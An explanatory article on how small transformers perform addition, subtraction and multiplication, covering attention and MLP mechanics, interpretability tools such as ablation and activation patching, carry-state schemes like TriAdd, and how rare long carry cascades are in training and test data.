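# How small transformers do arithmetic: combining pairs of tokens and chaining the results

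## Transformers, digit tokens and the tools for testing what a part does

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Today's language models are transformers, but a transformer can also be small enough to train in under an hour on one graphics card. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained small transformers on addition, subtraction and multiplication to find out how the models reach their answers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

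Written arithmetic mostly works on pairs of digits. To add two numbers (the operands), one takes a digit from each, works out a small result for that pair, and passes any carry to the next column. Long multiplication does much the same with products of digits. In a transformer, each digit has its own position in the sequence, and most parts of the network act on one position at a time. The network therefore has to bring the two digits together, compute a value from them, and use that value in later parts.

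### One sum, token by token

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, gave every answer one more digit than the operands, with a leading zero where necessary. In that format, 45 + 38 is written as 45+38=083. A token is the unit of text the model handles. Here each digit and each operator is one token, so the line has nine tokens.

The model first looks up a vector for every token, its embedding. It also needs information about position, usually a second vector added to the first, since otherwise the 8 in 38 and the 8 in 083 would start out identical. From then on each of the nine positions has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the layers of the network do nothing but read from these vectors and add to them. A layer has two stages. If h stands for the stream as it enters, then

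h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier parts have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this fact. A sum can be taken apart, so one can ask what a single part contributed, and information that one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some part actively cancels it.

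After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. The model predicts the first answer digit, 0, at the position of "=". It then adds the 0 to the sequence, predicts the 8 at the position of the 0, and predicts the 3 at the position of the 8. Each answer digit is therefore predicted at the position just before its own, which matters when a paper reports that the tens digit "is computed at" some token.

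These models are decoders, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. At the 3 in 45+38, the network has access to 4, 5, + and 3, but not to the 8.

### What an attention head does

The attention stage of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A head moves information from one position to another in two separable operations. Write xᵢ for the stream at the receiving position and xⱼ for the stream at a possible source. The head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O. It computes a query Qxᵢ and a key Kxⱼ, and takes their dot product as a score for the pair:

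score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)

A softmax function turns the scores over all permitted sources into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. (In practice the scores are first divided by a constant.) The head then adds to position i the vector

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OVxⱼ

The matrices Q and K form the head's query-key part, which determines which positions the head attends to. The matrices V and O form its output-value part, which determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes the copy. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one records the weights Aᵢⱼ and holds them fixed, everything else the head does is linear. Suppose a head at the position that predicts the tens digit puts half its weight on the 4 and half on the 3. It then writes the average of the two copied vectors, and a later part, typically the MLP, has to turn that average into a 7.

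The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It performs the same operation at all nine positions, using only the vector at that position each time. The same is true of the embedding and the final scoring step. Only attention moves information between positions, so any value that depends on both the 5 and the 8 must be downstream of an attention head that moved information about at least one of them. Without attention, the model would produce the same first digit for every question, because the token at that position is always "=".

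### How a later head builds on an earlier one

With more than one layer, the vectors xᵢ and xⱼ that a head reads already contain what earlier heads wrote. This can matter in three places in the formula above, and Elhage and colleagues name a kind of composition after each. In Q-composition, the earlier output feeds the later head's query and changes which keys it matches. In K-composition, it feeds the keys and changes which source positions match the query. Both change the attention pattern. V-composition leaves the pattern alone and changes the information that the later head copies. The earlier head has already copied information to position j, and the later head copies it from there to position i. Two heads linked in this way behave like one longer-range head, whose pattern is the product of the two separate patterns.

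The best-known example comes from text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a two-layer model can predict C. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity one place to the right, so the position of C now encodes that the previous token was B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to C and raises the score of C as the next token. This is K-composition, because the first head changed the keys that the second head uses to find C. In the two-layer, attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, K-composition was the only kind of composition with any real effect.

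We should not expect the same balance in arithmetic. If an early layer computes that 5 + 8 produces a carry and stores this result at the position of the 8, a later head can fetch the result through its values without needing the two digits. An MLP may well have computed the stored result, and a later head reads an MLP's output through the same three inputs. Through its queries and keys, a head could also use earlier results to determine which column it reads next. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given model does either.

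### Carries run the wrong way

People add from the right because carries travel from right to left, but the model has to write the leftmost digit first. Quirke and Barez observe that this rules out the method taught in school. In 45 + 38, the tens digit is 8 rather than 7 because 5 + 8 carries a 1, so the model must compute that carry one step before it writes the units digit.

When the model reaches "=", it can attend to every digit of the question. But it must work out every carry that affects the first answer digit within a fixed number of layers, before it has written any of the lower answer digits. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the example 555+448=+1003, in a format that includes a sign. The hundreds digits sum to 9 and so do the tens, so the leading 1 depends entirely on the carry from the units, 5+8. The order of the digits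 doesn't help either. The model has both hundreds digits once it reads the first digit of the second operand, but it has both units digits only at the last token before "=".

### Why arithmetic makes a good test bed

For most neural network tasks, nobody has an independent statement of the correct procedure, so a plausible explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. For addition, the right answer to every question is known. Long carries are known to be the hard cases, and researchers can easily generate as many as they need. Quirke and colleagues stress both points, and add that their models could not have memorised the answers, because there are ten billion distinct five-digit additions, while the models had around ten million parameters and a training run covered only a few million examples. A model that small also takes little compute to retrain from a different random start, so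 researchers can check whether a finding belongs to the task or only to one network.

We can know the answer without knowing the model's method, though. Several procedures add correctly, and a trained network may use one that no person would write down. But if a part is supposed to carry a certain piece of information, knowing the answer lets us predict which digit should change when that information changes, and to what.

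### The tools

An attention map is a grid of one head's weights Aᵢⱼ on a given input, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. If the row for "=" has its weight on the 5 and the 8, the head may be supplying the units pair. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that the map indicates where information may flow from, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction needs it. Heads also tend to put their weight on some default token when no other token is relevant, and the vector copied from it is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore prefer to scale each weight by the length of the vector it multiplies. Beyond the first layer, the position of the 8 may also hold information from other positions.

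Ablation removes or replaces a part's output to test which answers the model then gets wrong. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which is simple but can give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over many inputs, which removes only the variation between questions. Resample ablation substitutes the part's output on another question, so later layers receive a realistic vector with the wrong information. All three can show that a part matters and which answer digits depend on it, but not what it computes. If removing a part does no harm, another part may be duplicating its work.

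Researchers can also run the reverse test, keeping a proposed circuit (a set of connected parts said to do the job together) and ablating everything else. Quirke and colleagues did this on a five-digit addition model. They counted each attention head or MLP at one token position as a separate node and kept 48 of 152 nodes. The model retained 0.94 of its original accuracy with mean ablation of the rest, and 0.62 with resample ablation. A random set of 48 nodes retained none of the accuracy under either method. The type of ablation affects the result so much that a reported accuracy means little unless the type is also given.

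Activation patching is a more targeted test. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first uses a clean input and saves the model's internal values. The second uses a corrupted input. The third uses the corrupted input again, but replaces one internal value with its saved counterpart. Suppose the clean question is 45+38=083, the corrupted one is 45+32=077, and a node is thought to deliver only the carry out of the units column. Patching that node from the first question into the second should then give 087, because the carry raises the tens digit and leaves the units digit unchanged. That answer is wrong for both questions, so it is hard to explain except by the proposed role. If the result were 083, the node would be supplying the units digit as well.

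The choice of corrupted input affects the results. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a token for a similar one with adding random noise to its embedding. When they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, the noise method gave a peak two to five times as high as the swap did. They recommend the swap, because noise can put the network into states it never enters otherwise. This advice is easy to follow in arithmetic, where another valid sum is always available. They also prefer to measure the effect as a difference between two scores (here, the score for 8 minus the score for 7), partly because measuring the probability of the right answer can miss parts of the network that make that answer less likely.

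Terms vary between papers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts replacing an activation with zero or a mean value as a form of activation patching. Many others call those replacements "ablation" and use "patching" only when the new value is taken from a chosen input.

Path patching applies the same replacement to a single connection between two parts. The receiving part gets the substituted value, while every other part that uses the sender's output gets the original. This can establish that a particular head passes the carry to a particular MLP, whereas ordinary patching shows only that the head's output matters somewhere downstream. The drawback is that the number of connections to test grows much faster than the number of parts.

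A probe is a separate, simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from the network's internal values. High accuracy shows that the quantity can be read from those values. It does not show that the network uses it, as Barez and colleagues emphasise, and a strong enough probe may compute the quantity itself. Probes for carries are especially likely to mislead in this way. To tell whether 5 + 8 reaches 10, a probe only has to add two numbers and compare the total with a threshold, which a linear probe can do. If a position holds only the two digits, in separately readable form, a linear probe can report the carry there with perfect accuracy even though the network has not computed it.

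Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a part's output vectors over many questions and, without using labels, finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Researchers can then plot the outputs along the first two directions. Quirke and colleagues coloured such plots by whether a digit pair definitely carries, definitely does not, or sums to 9, in which case the carry depends on the lower columns. They found three distinct clusters, which is good evidence that the head's output distinguishes the three cases. But later layers may not use the directions of greatest variance, and a plot cannot show whether they do. Quirke and colleagues rate their confidence in PCA as medium, one level below ablation and activation patching.

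## How attention and an MLP turn two tokens into one value

The models in this field depend on a basic operation called pair lookup, which produces a value that depends on two particular tokens. We can largely work out from the formulas for attention and the MLP, without experiments, how much of this operation a head can do and how much it must leave to the MLP.

### A hundred points from two sets of ten

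Take a head that puts weight α on a digit a of the first operand, weight 1−α on the digit b in the same column of the second, and no weight anywhere else. Suppose for now that α is the same whatever the digits are. Write A(a) for the vector that the head copies from the first position and B(b) for the vector that it copies from the second. The head then outputs

αA(a) + (1−α)B(b)

There are ten possible vectors A and ten possible vectors B, so the 100 digit pairs become at most 100 points. The head's outputs form the Minkowski sum of the ten vectors αA(a) and the ten vectors (1−α)B(b), which is the set of all results of adding a vector from the first set to a vector from the second. This looks like a small copy of the second set placed at each of the ten points of the first. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) derived this form in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* and found the nested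 clusters it predicts in a trained multiplication model.

Some of the 100 points may coincide. If the head copies only the identity of the digit and ignores its position, A and B are the same function. If α is also ½, the pairs (3,5) and (5,3) both give ½A(3) + ½A(5), and at most 55 distinct points remain. This is fine for addition, because 3+5 and 5+3 have the same answer, but not for subtraction, where 5−3 is 2 while 3−5 gives 8 and a borrow. No later part of the model can separate inputs that arrive as the same vector, so a subtraction model needs unequal weights, copied vectors that include the position, or a second head that fetches one of the digits separately.

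Pairs with the same sum usually remain distinct. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, describes a variant in which the head works at the position of one digit and fetches the other. The residual stream there already contains the first digit, so the layer adds the two vectors. Kruthoff calls this addition naive because the result still differs between 2+1 and 3+0, and the rest of the model has to correct for that. All pairs with the same sum would coincide only if the ten digit vectors were evenly spaced along a straight line. The 55 points would then collapse to 19, one for each sum from 0 to 18.

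### What a linear readout can do

Suppose the vectors do lie on such a line, so that the stream contains the number a+b. The final matrix can then give each candidate answer c the score

c·a + c·b − c²/2

This score equals ½(a+b)² − ½(c − (a+b))². The first term is the same for every c, and the second lowers the score unless c = a+b, so the correct sum has the highest score. For 3+5, the candidates 7, 8 and 9 score 31.5, 32 and 31.5. If every number up to 18 had its own token, an attention head and a readout could add two digits without an MLP.

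A linear readout can also detect whether a pair of digits carries, because a+b − 9.5 is positive exactly when it does. But column addition also needs the digit sum, (a+b) mod 10, which drops from 9 back to 0 when a+b reaches 10.

### Why additive scores cannot wrap around

With fixed attention weights and no MLP, the score of each answer c is something that depends on a plus something that depends on b:

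f(c, a) + g(c, b)

Adding more heads does not change this, because a sum of such expressions has the same form. Larger embeddings do not change it either. For any n above 1, no choice of f and g gives (a+b) mod n the highest score for every pair (a, b).

To prove it, assume that some choice works. The right class must then beat every other class, and in particular the class one above it. For every pair (a, b), counting classes modulo n,

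f(a+b, a) + g(a+b, b) > f(a+b+1, a) + g(a+b+1, b)

Summing these inequalities over all n² pairs gives a contradiction. When a is fixed and b runs through its n values, the classes a+b and a+b+1 each take every value exactly once, so the f terms on each side add up to the total of f(c, a) over all c. The same argument with b fixed shows that the g terms on each side have equal totals. The two sides are therefore equal, but the strict inequalities require the left side to be larger.

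For n = 2 the task is exclusive or, the textbook example of a function that a single linear layer cannot compute. The argument does not apply to ordinary addition because the correct answers range from a to a+9, a different set for each a, so the totals need not match. Layer normalisation just before the readout makes no difference unless it includes a learned bias. It divides all the scores for a pair by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged.

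The same obstacle arises in language. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in a series of posts on how language models recall facts, studied how the model Pythia 2.8B gets from a two-token name to an athlete's sport. For any additive f,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If a neuron responds to the sum of the two name tokens and fires for both real basketball players, it must therefore also fire for at least one of the invented ones. The team turned the equation into a measure called the non-linear excess. For digits, it takes two values of a and two of b, which make four pairs, and combines a quantity's values on those pairs with signs +, −, −, +. The result is zero for any additive quantity, meaning a function of a plus a function of b. The carry is 1 for (5,5) and 0 for (4,5), (5,4) and (4,4), so its excess is 1.

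This also shows why the readout above isn't enough for a later column, which needs a carry of exactly 0 or 1. The number a+b − 9.5 is additive, but that carry is not, so some nonlinear step has to produce it.

### An MLP worked out by hand

The usual nonlinear function in these small models is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Write s for a+b. Two hidden neurons are enough for the carry:

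carry = ReLU(s−9) − ReLU(s−10)

digit sum = s − 10 · carry

| s | ReLU(s−9) | ReLU(s−10) | Carry | Digit sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

When s is at most 9, both neurons output 0. From s = 10 upwards, both terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1. The number s is already in the residual stream, so the MLP only has to subtract ten times the carry from it. If a head with equal weights supplies s/2 instead of s, the first matrix of the MLP can double it. The readout described earlier, applied to the digit sum, then picks the right token.

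The unit also copes with an incoming carry. If an earlier part has added 1 to s, the largest possible value is 19, which gives a carry of 10−9 = 1 and a digit of 9. One extra neuron identifies the uncertain carry state U, where the digits sum to exactly 9:

ReLU(s−8) − 2·ReLU(s−9) + ReLU(s−10)

This is 1 at s = 9 and 0 at every other whole number. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) uses the same three-neuron indicator, shifted to whichever value is needed, in a theoretical construction of decimal addition.

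People have built complete adders along these lines. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Several entries with hand-set weights combine a ReLU carry detector with the parabolic readout derived above. The leaderboard lists a hand-coded model with 10 parameters and a trained one with 62, both with perfect accuracy on the test set. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent designed a 5-parameter adder in a single eight-minute run. This adder replaces the ReLUs with a sigmoid, a smooth step function, and gets all 10,010 test additions right. Each carry reaches the next column only through answer digits already written, so the model must write the units digit first.

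Such models prove that a transformer can add this way, but they do not show whether training would find the method. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes a trained entry that comes close. Its ten digits lie on a circular arc, with a vertical coordinate that rises with the digit. A head averages two digits with roughly equal weights, and the MLP detects from the average height whether their sum has reached 10. Because the digits lie on a curve, pairs with the same sum do not have exactly the same average height, but the method works as long as this error never pushes a pair across the threshold. Larger trained models show a similar threshold. When Quirke and colleagues gradually varied the input to the part that combines carries, its output changed like a step function.

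### Multiplying with squares

A product is not additive either, but sums and squares are enough to obtain it:

ab = ((a+b)² − (a−b)²) / 4

For 7 and 8 this is (225 − 1)/4 = 56. ReLUs can produce the squares exactly on whole numbers. For s from 0 to 18,

s² = s + 2·[ReLU(s−1) + ReLU(s−2) + … + ReLU(s−17)]

At s = 3, for example, this gives 3 + 2·(2+1) = 9. One square takes 17 neurons where the carry took two.

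The term (a−b)² requires information about the difference, which a head with equal weights and shared values does not supply if the digit embeddings lie on a line. If each embedding also includes the digit's square, the model can compute the product without the difference. The head then outputs a²+b² along with a+b, and since ab = ((a+b)² − (a²+b²))/2, the only square the MLP has to compute is (a+b)².

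A model that only had to name the product of two nonzero digits could do so without an MLP. It could add log a and log b, as a slide rule does, and the readout could pick the candidate whose logarithm best matches the sum. In long multiplication, however, the model has to add each partial product to others, so it needs the number ab itself.

### How large a stored table would be

A network might instead store the answers. The size of the table depends on what the model uses to look them up.

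| Lookup by | Entries | Digit pairs per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Both digits | 100 | 1 |
| Sum, 0 to 18 | 19 | 1 to 10 |
| Digit sum | 10 | 10 |
| Carry state (0, U, 1) | 3 | 45, 10, 45 |

A single neuron can hold one row of the largest table. Suppose the stream has a separate direction for each possible digit in each operand, with the value 1 if that digit is present and 0 otherwise. The neuron ReLU([a=3] + [b=5] − 1) then fires only for (3,5). A hundred such neurons, one for each pair, can store any function of two digits.

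Looking up by the sum s takes fewer neurons. Any function of s can be drawn as at most 18 straight segments joining its values at the 19 possible sums. Each ReLU can change the slope at one point, so 18 neurons and a constant are enough. The two smallest tables, for the digit sum and the carry state, each discard information. The digit sum is the same for 2+1 and 6+7, and the carry state is the same for every pair that reaches 10. Together, the digit sum and the carry state determine s.

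Quirke and Barez proposed a table of this kind for their one-layer addition model. They suggest that, to predict a middle digit of the answer, one head supplies the digit sum of that column (ten values), a second supplies the carry state of the column to its right (three values), and a third supplies whether the column after that carries (two values). The MLP then stores the right answer digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. A table indexed by the raw digits of all three columns would need a million entries. They state that they have not proven the 60-entry table experimentally. It also faces a difficulty, because a first-layer head with fixed weights outputs a sum of two vectors, which is not yet a digit sum or a carry state. The MLP would have to sort those sums into categories and look up the answer in the same pass.

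### The MLP as a key-value memory

The idea that an MLP stores entries comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the layer as

MLP(x) = ReLU(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The layer compares the input x with every key, sets negative matches to zero, and adds up the values in proportion to the matches that remain. This is nearly the formula for attention, but with stored vectors in place of tokens and no softmax to make the weights sum to one. More recent work, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), still starts from this key-value view.

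Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 keys per layer. They picked 160 keys at random and showed annotators the 25 training passages that best matched each one. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text that ends with a particular word or refers to television shows. But a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it. The layer's prediction therefore usually came from a combination of values, whereas a table lookup would return a single entry.

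The hand-built carry unit fits the same equation. It has two keys, which respond when s is above 9 and above 10, and two values, +1 and −1 along the carry direction. At s = 15 both keys are active, with strengths 6 and 5, and the carry is their difference, 1. The unit calculates this without storing an entry for 15, so an MLP can be described as a key-value memory whether it stores answers or calculates them.

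### Telling a table from a formula

We can't answer that question from the network's outputs. In a later post of its series, Google DeepMind's team points out that on a finite set of inputs, one can describe any neuron exactly by listing its output for each input, and the whole network as a sum of such lists. They argue that no better description exists for pure memorisation, because the examples share no features that help to predict the answer. For a task with a general rule, shared features may allow a much shorter description. In digit addition, the obvious shared feature is the sum s. To say that a network uses a formula is therefore to claim that its internal values vary with s, or some other shared feature, and that a few operations on that feature give the answer.

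That claim can be tested by removing neurons or by withholding a pair from training. Removing the neuron for (3,5) from the 100-entry table breaks only that pair. Removing ReLU(s−10) from the carry unit breaks all 36 pairs with a sum of 11 or more, because the carry becomes too large. At s = 15, for instance, it is 6 instead of 1. If a pair is withheld from training in every column, a network that stores pairs one by one has no entry for it, but one that computes s can still add it.

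The 60-entry table has a rival of this kind. Let s₃ be the sum of the digits in the column being predicted, and s₂ and s₁ the sums of the next two columns to the right. Compute

s₃ + s₂/10 + s₁/100

then round down and keep the last digit. In 555+448 the three sums are 9, 9 and 13, which gives 10.03 and so the digit 0, the hundreds digit of 1003. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* proposes these weights for a hand-built model and estimates that they would add ten-digit numbers with 99.5% accuracy, the failures being carries that run past the three-column window. The 60-entry table has the same window. The two methods therefore agree on every question, including the ones they both get wrong, and only the values inside the network can distinguish them.

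### When the attention weights depend on the digits

Everything so far has assumed that α is fixed, but the scores behind the attention weights can depend on the digits. Suppose a head at "=" gives each digit a score u that depends only on that digit. Its weight on a is then

α = 1 / (1 + exp(u(b) − u(a)))

which depends on both digits, so the output is no longer additive. If u rises steeply with the digit, nearly all the weight goes to the larger one and the head outputs approximately max(a, b). Its non-linear excess on the digits 0 and 1 is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The head has done something nonlinear before any MLP has acted.

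A head can also multiply. It adds a weight times a copied vector, and the weight, as Elhage and colleagues note, depends on the receiving token as well as the source. Let the head work at the position of b and choose between the digit a and a default token from which it copies nothing. If the score for a is 0.1·b and the score for the default token is zero, the weight on a is close to ½ + 0.025·b. When the head copies the number a, its output is about

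0.5·a + 0.025·ab

The second term contains the product. Another head, or the skip connection, can cancel the term that depends only on a. For a = 7 and b = 8, the approximation gives 4.90 and the exact softmax gives 4.83. They differ because the softmax is only roughly linear, and the error grows with the scores.

Researchers disagree about whether trained models use this second route. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer model on addition modulo 59. They concluded that models with ordinary attention can use it to multiply the sines and cosines that encode the two numbers. Models with constant attention weights also reached perfect accuracy, by averaging the two embeddings and leaving the nonlinear step to the MLP, so multiplication inside attention isn't necessary. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja,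 McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed networks of both kinds, including trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that in each network the input to an MLP neuron is close to a function of *a* plus a function of *b*. Their results suggest that a circuit that multiplies inside attention is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training on this task.

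## Setting up the task: what each digit pair must supply, and what data to train on

A head and an MLP can combine two digits in several ways, so it helps to write down which values addition requires before looking for them in a trained network. Quirke and Barez did this for their one-layer model to describe what any correct algorithm must do. They used the description only for analysis, not for training. We can also use such a description to identify questions hard enough to expose an incomplete method.

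### Digit sum, carry state and resolved carry

Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Let aₙ and bₙ be the two digits in column n, and sₙ their sum. Three quantities are enough:

digit sum: SAₙ = sₙ mod 10

carry state: STₙ = 1 if sₙ ≥ 10, U if sₙ = 9, 0 if sₙ ≤ 8

resolved carry: SVₙ = 1 if sₙ + SVₙ₋₁ ≥ 10, otherwise 0

No carry enters the units column, so SV₋₁ = 0. The answer digit in column n is (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10, and the extra digit at the front of the answer is the resolved carry out of the highest column. The digit sum and the carry state each depend on only one digit pair, so pair lookup can supply them. The resolved carry may depend on every column to the right.

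A method that summarises a column before dealing with the lower ones must distinguish at least three carry states, depending on whether the digit pair never carries, always carries, or carries only when it receives a carry. A yes-or-no flag for whether a pair carries by itself would treat 1+1 and 5+4 alike, although an incoming carry makes only 5+4 carry. Three states are enough to work out the carries, because two pairs in the same state pass on the same carry when given the same incoming carry.

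Quirke and Barez used other names, which still appear in the literature:

| Older name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Base Add | the digit sum |
| Make Carry 1 | the carry state is 1 |
| Make Sum 9 | the carry state is U |
| Use Carry 1 | add the carry from the column to the right |
| Use Sum 9 | pass a carry on through a column that sums to 9 |

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, an earlier version of their paper on addition and subtraction, chose the three-valued state after rejecting two other schemes. One kept separate flags for "carries" and "sums to 9". Under that scheme, the first answer digit of a five-digit sum needs a formula with five alternatives, and they judged that the model had too few useful nodes before that point to compute it. The other scheme stored each column's full sum, from 0 to 18, but had no use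 for some nodes the model relied on. These arguments suggest that the three-valued state fits the model's nodes better than the other schemes do, but experiments on a trained model's internal values are needed to test whether it computes the three states.

### Combining the states

Quirke and colleagues call the rule for combining two neighbouring columns TriAdd. If X is the state of the higher column and Y that of the lower,

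TriAdd(X, Y) = X if X is 0 or 1, and Y if X is U

The resolved carry is then SVₙ = TriAdd(STₙ, SVₙ₋₁). The order of the arguments matters, since TriAdd(1, 0) is 1 and TriAdd(0, 1) is 0, but the rule is associative. If X is 0 or 1, TriAdd(TriAdd(X, Y), Z) and TriAdd(X, TriAdd(Y, Z)) both equal X. If X is U, both equal TriAdd(Y, Z). A row of states therefore combines to the first one from the left that isn't U. The resolved carry out of a column is the state of the nearest column, starting with that column and moving right, whose digits do not sum to 9, or 0 if there is no such column.

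This is useful to a network with too few layers to work through the columns one after another. It could combine five columns in three rounds, for instance by merging two pairs of neighbouring columns, then merging the two results, then merging in the remaining column.

In the early version of the paper, TriAdd returned U for a higher column in state 0 and a lower one in state 1, on the grounds that any answer other than 1 would do. That works if you group the columns from the right, but it breaks associativity. In 155+155=310, the states are 0, 1, 1. Grouping from the left gives U for the first two columns and then 1 for all three, which wrongly indicates a carry out of the hundreds.

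Here is 555+448=1003, column by column:

| Column | Digits | Digit sum | Carry state | Carry in | Answer digit | Resolved carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5+8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 5+4 | 9 | U | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5+4 | 9 | U | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry is the leading 1. If the units digit 8 becomes a 4, all three states are U, so no carry starts and all four digits of the answer change, giving 0999.

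### How rare long cascades are

Of the 100 digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 8 or less. With uniformly random digits, a column therefore produces a carry with probability 0.45 without an incoming carry and 0.55 with one. *Biorthogonal eigenvectors of the Holte carry matrix and cascade-free enumeration* (2026) studies this process as a chain of columns that generate, propagate or kill a carry (states 1, U and 0). The probability of a carry settles near one half almost immediately, so random training data contains plenty of ordinary carries.

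Long cascades are rare in random questions. The chance that k particular columns all sum to 9 is 0.1ᵏ, and the column to their right must also start a carry, so the chance of the whole cascade is 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ. For a carry that starts in the units and runs the full length of a five-digit sum, k is 4, which gives 45 questions in a million. For ten digits it is fewer than one in two billion, so a test on a million random questions will almost certainly not contain one.

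Measurements agree with this. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that about 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ of random five-digit sums have a cascade of length 4. The formula gives 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ if the length includes the column that starts the carry, as *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) defines it.

High accuracy on random questions can therefore hide a complete failure on one kind of question. Quirke and Barez found that their one-layer model handles 45+55=100 but doesn't reliably handle 445+555=1000, where the carry has to pass through two columns. When digits are drawn uniformly, 1.35% of five-digit questions have a carry that passes through two or more columns. Quirke and colleagues later counted 12,621 errors in a million for a one-layer model, or 1.26%. The closeness of the two rates suggests that failure on these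 carries accounts for most of the errors, although an error count can't prove it.

Published frequencies need checking too. The early version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues gives the share of questions in which a carry cascades all the way as about 2% for five digits and about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for ten. These numbers equal 0.45⁵ and 0.45¹⁰, the chance that every column reaches 10 by itself, as in 99999+99999, which has five carries but no cascade. The true five-digit figure is about 400 times smaller than 2%, much closer to the 0.002% given in the paper's own text.

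The remedy is to build test sets by type of carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) uses five sets of 100 three-digit sums. In one set, a carry cascades from the units to the hundreds. In another, the tens digits sum to 9 but no carry arrives. The second set is a control for the first, because a model that treated every digit sum of 9 as a carry would pass the first and fail the second. Sorting only by the number of carries isn't enough, because 99999+99999 and 55555+44445 have the same number but only the latter has a cascade. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) balances its random problems by the number of columns that produce a carry, but also adds separate groups with no carry, one isolated carry, and a carry through every column.

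### The same list for subtraction

For a−b, the difference modulo 10, MDₙ = (aₙ − bₙ) mod 10, replaces the digit sum. The borrow state is 1 if aₙ < bₙ, 0 if aₙ > bₙ, and U if the digits are equal, because an equal pair borrows only if the column to its right does. TriAdd combines these states into a resolved borrow MVₙ as before, and the answer digit is (MDₙ − MVₙ₋₁) mod 10. The frequencies also match those for addition, since 45 of the 100 digit pairs borrow, 45 don't, and 10 are undecided.

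Quirke and colleagues give the example 33333−23338=+09995. The units column borrows from the next column. The next three columns have equal digits, so each passes the borrow on and its result changes from 0 to 9. In the highest column, 3−2=1, and the borrow reduces this to 0.

When the first operand is smaller, the answer is −(b−a), and its digits come from the reversed difference NDₙ = (bₙ − aₙ) mod 10. Reversing the operands swaps the borrow states 0 and 1 and leaves U unchanged, so a model could reuse the comparisons it has already made. It must also determine whether a is less than b, which is true exactly when the resolved borrow out of the highest column is 1. In 523−527 the hundreds and tens are equal, so the sign depends on the units. The sign is the first token of the answer, so subtraction, like addition, can require its longest chain at the first step.

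### Tokens, digit order and padding

Attention can fetch the two digits of a column directly if each digit is its own token. With one token per number, five-digit operands need a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and each embedding must encode its number's digits for the model to use them. One token per number suits modular addition over a small range, where each number is already a single symbol.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained four-layer models on three-digit addition, varying the formats of the question and the answer separately. However the question was written, models learned quickly and reliably when they wrote the answer digit by digit, but not when they had to produce it as one token. Their explanation is that a single token such as 578 requires all three digits in one pass, and the training signal doesn't show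 which of them was wrong. The best checkpoints reached 100% accuracy when both question and answer were written in digits, 85.3% when both used whole numbers, and near 99% in both mixed formats, so the format of the question seems to matter as well.

Addition is much easier when the model writes the units digit first. The carry out of a column is then 1 exactly when the answer digit just written is smaller than the sum of the two question digits in that column. In the tens column of 555+448, for example, the answer digit 0 is less than 5+4=9, so there is a carry. The model therefore needs only a few digits at each step, however long the cascade of carries. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compared the two digit orders on sums with up to 20 cascading carries. Accuracy stayed near perfect with the units first, but fell to 80% on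 the longest cascades with the highest digit first.

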